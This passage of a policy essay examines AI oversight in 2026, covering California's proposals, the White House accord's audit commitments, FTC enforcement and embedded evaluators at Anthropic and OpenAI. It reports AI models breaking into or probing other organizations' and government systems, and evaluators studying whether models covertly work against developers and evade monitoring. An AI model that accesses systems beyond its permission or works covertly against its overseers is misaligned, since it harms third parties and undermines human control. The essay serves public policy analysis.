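CalMatters lists a shorter deadline for reporting critical incidents (48 hours instead of 15 days) and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. It doesn't list larger fines, so even if a mandatory audit found the missing safeguard, the example developer could still be better off for having skipped it, unless the state shut the model down or victims sued.

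None of the recommendations has legal force yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign them. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act with its current ban on new state audit requirements, California might be unable to enforce much of the plan.

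## The White House accord and the incidents of 2026: audits without penalties

California's November plan can't take effect without new legislation, so the White House's voluntary approach was quicker. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short statement of commitments. Each company promises to have outsiders check its safety controls, but the accord sets no penalty for a company that doesn't.

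### The four commitments

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to do the following:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and make sure they don't hack into other systems
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that problems get fixed
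- work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who assesses whether the controls work as intended
- designate an independent committee of the board to receive everyone's reports and see that problems get fixed

The first commitment covers training as well as released products, so as written it applies to experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face. The EU's AI Act may not cover such models.

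As National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an independent auditor, how the auditor should test the controls, or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. No agency supervises the companies, and they don't have to publish the auditor's reports.

The company also decides what its controls are intended to do, and the auditor checks only whether they do it. If the example developer decided that its controls needn't include the $200 million safeguard, an honest auditor could still report that the controls were working as intended.

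Some deadlines followed on December 3, when administration officials met the signatories. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before the companies have to set the standards for the audits.

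### Punishing a broken promise as deception

Consumer protection law might provide the missing penalty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that by making their commitments public, the companies may have given the FTC grounds to punish them for breaking those commitments.

Under the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, the agency has to show that a company said or left out something in a way that is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, and that the point was material, meaning likely to affect customers' choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

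Some promises in the accord would be easy to test. If a company announced that it had hired an outside auditor but hadn't, the statement would be false. Proving that a company's controls weren't "robust" would be much harder, because the accord doesn't define the word.

A company could also argue that no customer chose a chatbot because of the accord. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim is material, and the accord mentions building trust with customers. But the agency would have a stronger case if the company had repeated the promise in its marketing or a sales contract.

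Even a successful case might cost the company little at first. The usual result is an order to stop the deception. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the agency has had a harder time making companies return money they gained by deceiving people.

Breaking an FTC order is more expensive. In 2025, the maximum penalty was about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure counts as a separate violation. If the example developer ignored an order for a year, and a court counted one violation a day, it would owe at most about $19 million, less than a tenth of its gain. The total can be far larger if each affected customer counts as a violation. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier FTC order on privacy. But the developer would have to be caught twice before it faced a fine like that, and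 the second case could come years after the first.

Deception law also doesn't stop a company from openly dropping a commitment. A developer that publicly withdrew from the accord and then dismissed its auditor would have broken a promise, but it would be hard to show that it had misled the customers who signed up afterward.

Cato worries that the government has too much discretion. Nobody has said which sanctions the government might use against a signatory. Cato mentions export controls, which it says the government has already used against Anthropic's models. A developer that can't tell whether breaking the accord would bring a modest FTC order or a market ban can't compare the expected penalty with what it would gain by breaking it. It might also conclude that staying on good terms with the administration matters more than passing the audit.

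### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had already made a more specific promise. On September 12, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged that his company would do the same.

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employees of METR, an outside evaluator, access to its internal systems. Six of them now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public. Earlier in the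 week of the announcement, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. The table shows what the main evaluators at both companies are doing.

| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, without approval but subject to redactions |
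| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a company risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Its findings, subject to redactions |
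| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Its findings, subject to redactions |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some lessons; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project involving six people. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. If both projects started when they were announced, Transluce would finish in late December and Apollo in March.

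Critics say these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

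Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, and a report with several refusals would itself be a warning. But an employee who told the evaluators that managers had skipped a safety test would have to trust that OpenAI wouldn't work out who the source was.

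Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the program and thinks it plausibly satisfies the accord but not Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI's announcement cites the accord but doesn't mention the pledge. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

Neither company has reached level 3 of the AI Assurance Levels, where the auditor can see every model and internal messages about safety. METR's access at Anthropic comes closer.

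### What an evaluator can say

METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows that an evaluator can criticize the company that chose it. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report in which the company argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence from elsewhere, but found that the report didn't adequately support it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR expected the company to revise the report.

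In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August edition. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR has less to lose from such findings than an ordinary audit firm. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic therefore can't threaten METR's fees the way a factory in Gujarat could threaten its auditor's. But it could decline to invite METR back, which would hurt METR because its work depends on access to a handful of companies.

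Redactions have been the bigger problem so far. METR also spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company's models were improving roughly twice as fast as a year earlier. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

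Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, and readers of financial audits don't see the underlying evidence either, but a second auditor or a regulator can inspect a financial auditor's files. Without a similar check on METR, the public has to trust its judgment of evidence that Anthropic chose to withhold.

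### How the year's incidents came to light

Several signatories disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into or probed other organizations' systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four cases at Anthropic and mentions testing incidents at OpenAI and Meta. The table covers the incidents with the clearest public timelines.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it | When the public knew | What followed |
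|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face, the victim | July 16 | Two outside investigations; questions from the EU; a lawsuit by California |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | Anthropic | July 30 | Questions from the EU |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government sites | Summer | OpenAI | Late September | OpenAI paused training of its latest models |

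OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives the dates of the first incident. Anadolu Agency reported the second in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Associated Press reported the third. The Press Trust of India reports a different trigger for the pause, an incident on September 20 that OpenAI disclosed within five days.

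The public learned of the incidents as soon as three days after the Hugging Face attack ended and as late as three or four months after Anthropic's earliest case. Hugging Face, a victim, made the fastest disclosure. It is a technology company with the skills to notice an intruder, whereas a small hospital might not have noticed one for months.

No outside auditor uncovered any of these incidents, but this is little evidence of how well auditors would perform, because none had been assigned to look. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack only afterward and published their reports about six weeks later. No American audit requirement was in force yet, so the companies can't have violated one.

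The table also can't show how many incidents nobody noticed. California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation holds up in court, most of the company's known incidents never made the news, and the count of 80 would still leave out any that nobody detected.

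Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 40 incidents in a training run and an outside evaluator finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The evaluator has found half of the incidents the company knew about. If it also found half of those the company missed, the true total is about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together they found 50, so about ten remain undetected. If only ten incidents were on both lists, the estimated total would rise to 120.

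METR's work at OpenAI could provide such a comparison, since METR will look for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. But the estimate would probably be too low, because incidents that are easy for one searcher to find are usually easy for the other.

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls for evaluators inside AI companies because tests of finished models come too late for problems like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo promotes itself as this kind of evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing seems right.

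Access alone wouldn't have been enough. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so an evaluator reading the company's alerts that week might have missed it too. The evaluator could have helped earlier by asking which internal models nobody was monitoring.

These incidents also had victims who could complain. A skipped safeguard that causes no harm, or a concealed test result, leaves no victim to report it, so such violations are probably less likely to be detected than this record suggests.

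### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can take effect quickly. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators 48 days after the accord. Illinois's audits will start about 18 months after the governor signed the law, and frontier developers will release several generations of models in that time.

They are also easier to change. National Law Review suggests that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than rules that specify how to build a model. Cato likes that companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. But letting companies choose their auditors was part of what went wrong in Gujarat.

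The best argument for the accord is probably that nobody yet knows how to write a good law on embedded evaluators. Legislators could watch the current projects to learn whether evaluators need to read internal messages, how often companies refuse to confirm what employees say, and which redactions were necessary. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but companies may write ones they already meet. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its commitments into law.

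The accord could also affect lawsuits before any legislature acts. Cato suggests that judges might come to treat it as the industry's standard of care, which could apply even to companies that never signed, though Cato acknowledges that this could take years of litigation. In the second worked example, victims had a 60 percent chance of winning their lawsuit, and the developer would restore its safeguard once that chance passed two-thirds. A judge who treated the accord as the standard of care might raise the chance above that threshold.

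### The freedom to leave

The main objection to voluntary commitments is that a company can drop them whenever keeping them becomes expensive. A $3 million audit costs the example developer less than an hour's revenue, so it has little reason to break a promise to hire an auditor. But suppose it has also promised to withdraw a model if the audit finds a danger, until the problem is fixed. If the model brings in a tenth of its revenue and the repair takes three months, keeping that promise would cost about $1 billion in sales. The developer would do better to break the promise unless it expected the damage to its reputation to cost more than that. Voluntary commitments are therefore least reliable when a model is dangerous and fixing it is expensive.

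Anthropic has already withdrawn a commitment of this kind, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it removed the pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the motive in its title. The condition about competitors suggests Anthropic reasoned that a company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals.

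That reasoning has some merit. If six developers posed equal risks and one of them paused, the total risk would fall by at most a sixth, and by less if its customers and researchers moved to the other five. But every developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

OpenAI's critics think it is also backing away from its pledge on evaluators. Three employees who had worked on safety said they feared this after the company fired them. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's words on access "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies supervise themselves. Koch helps whistleblowers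 at these companies, whom the accord does not protect.

Companies can also choose to strengthen a commitment. Seven months after dropping its pause pledge, Anthropic promised to admit evaluators, and METR's access there is now deeper than the accord requires. But Anthropic bears this burden alone, while a competitor can satisfy the accord with much less access. A law requiring the same access at every company would remove that disadvantage, and Anthropic could no longer cite its rivals as a reason to withdraw.
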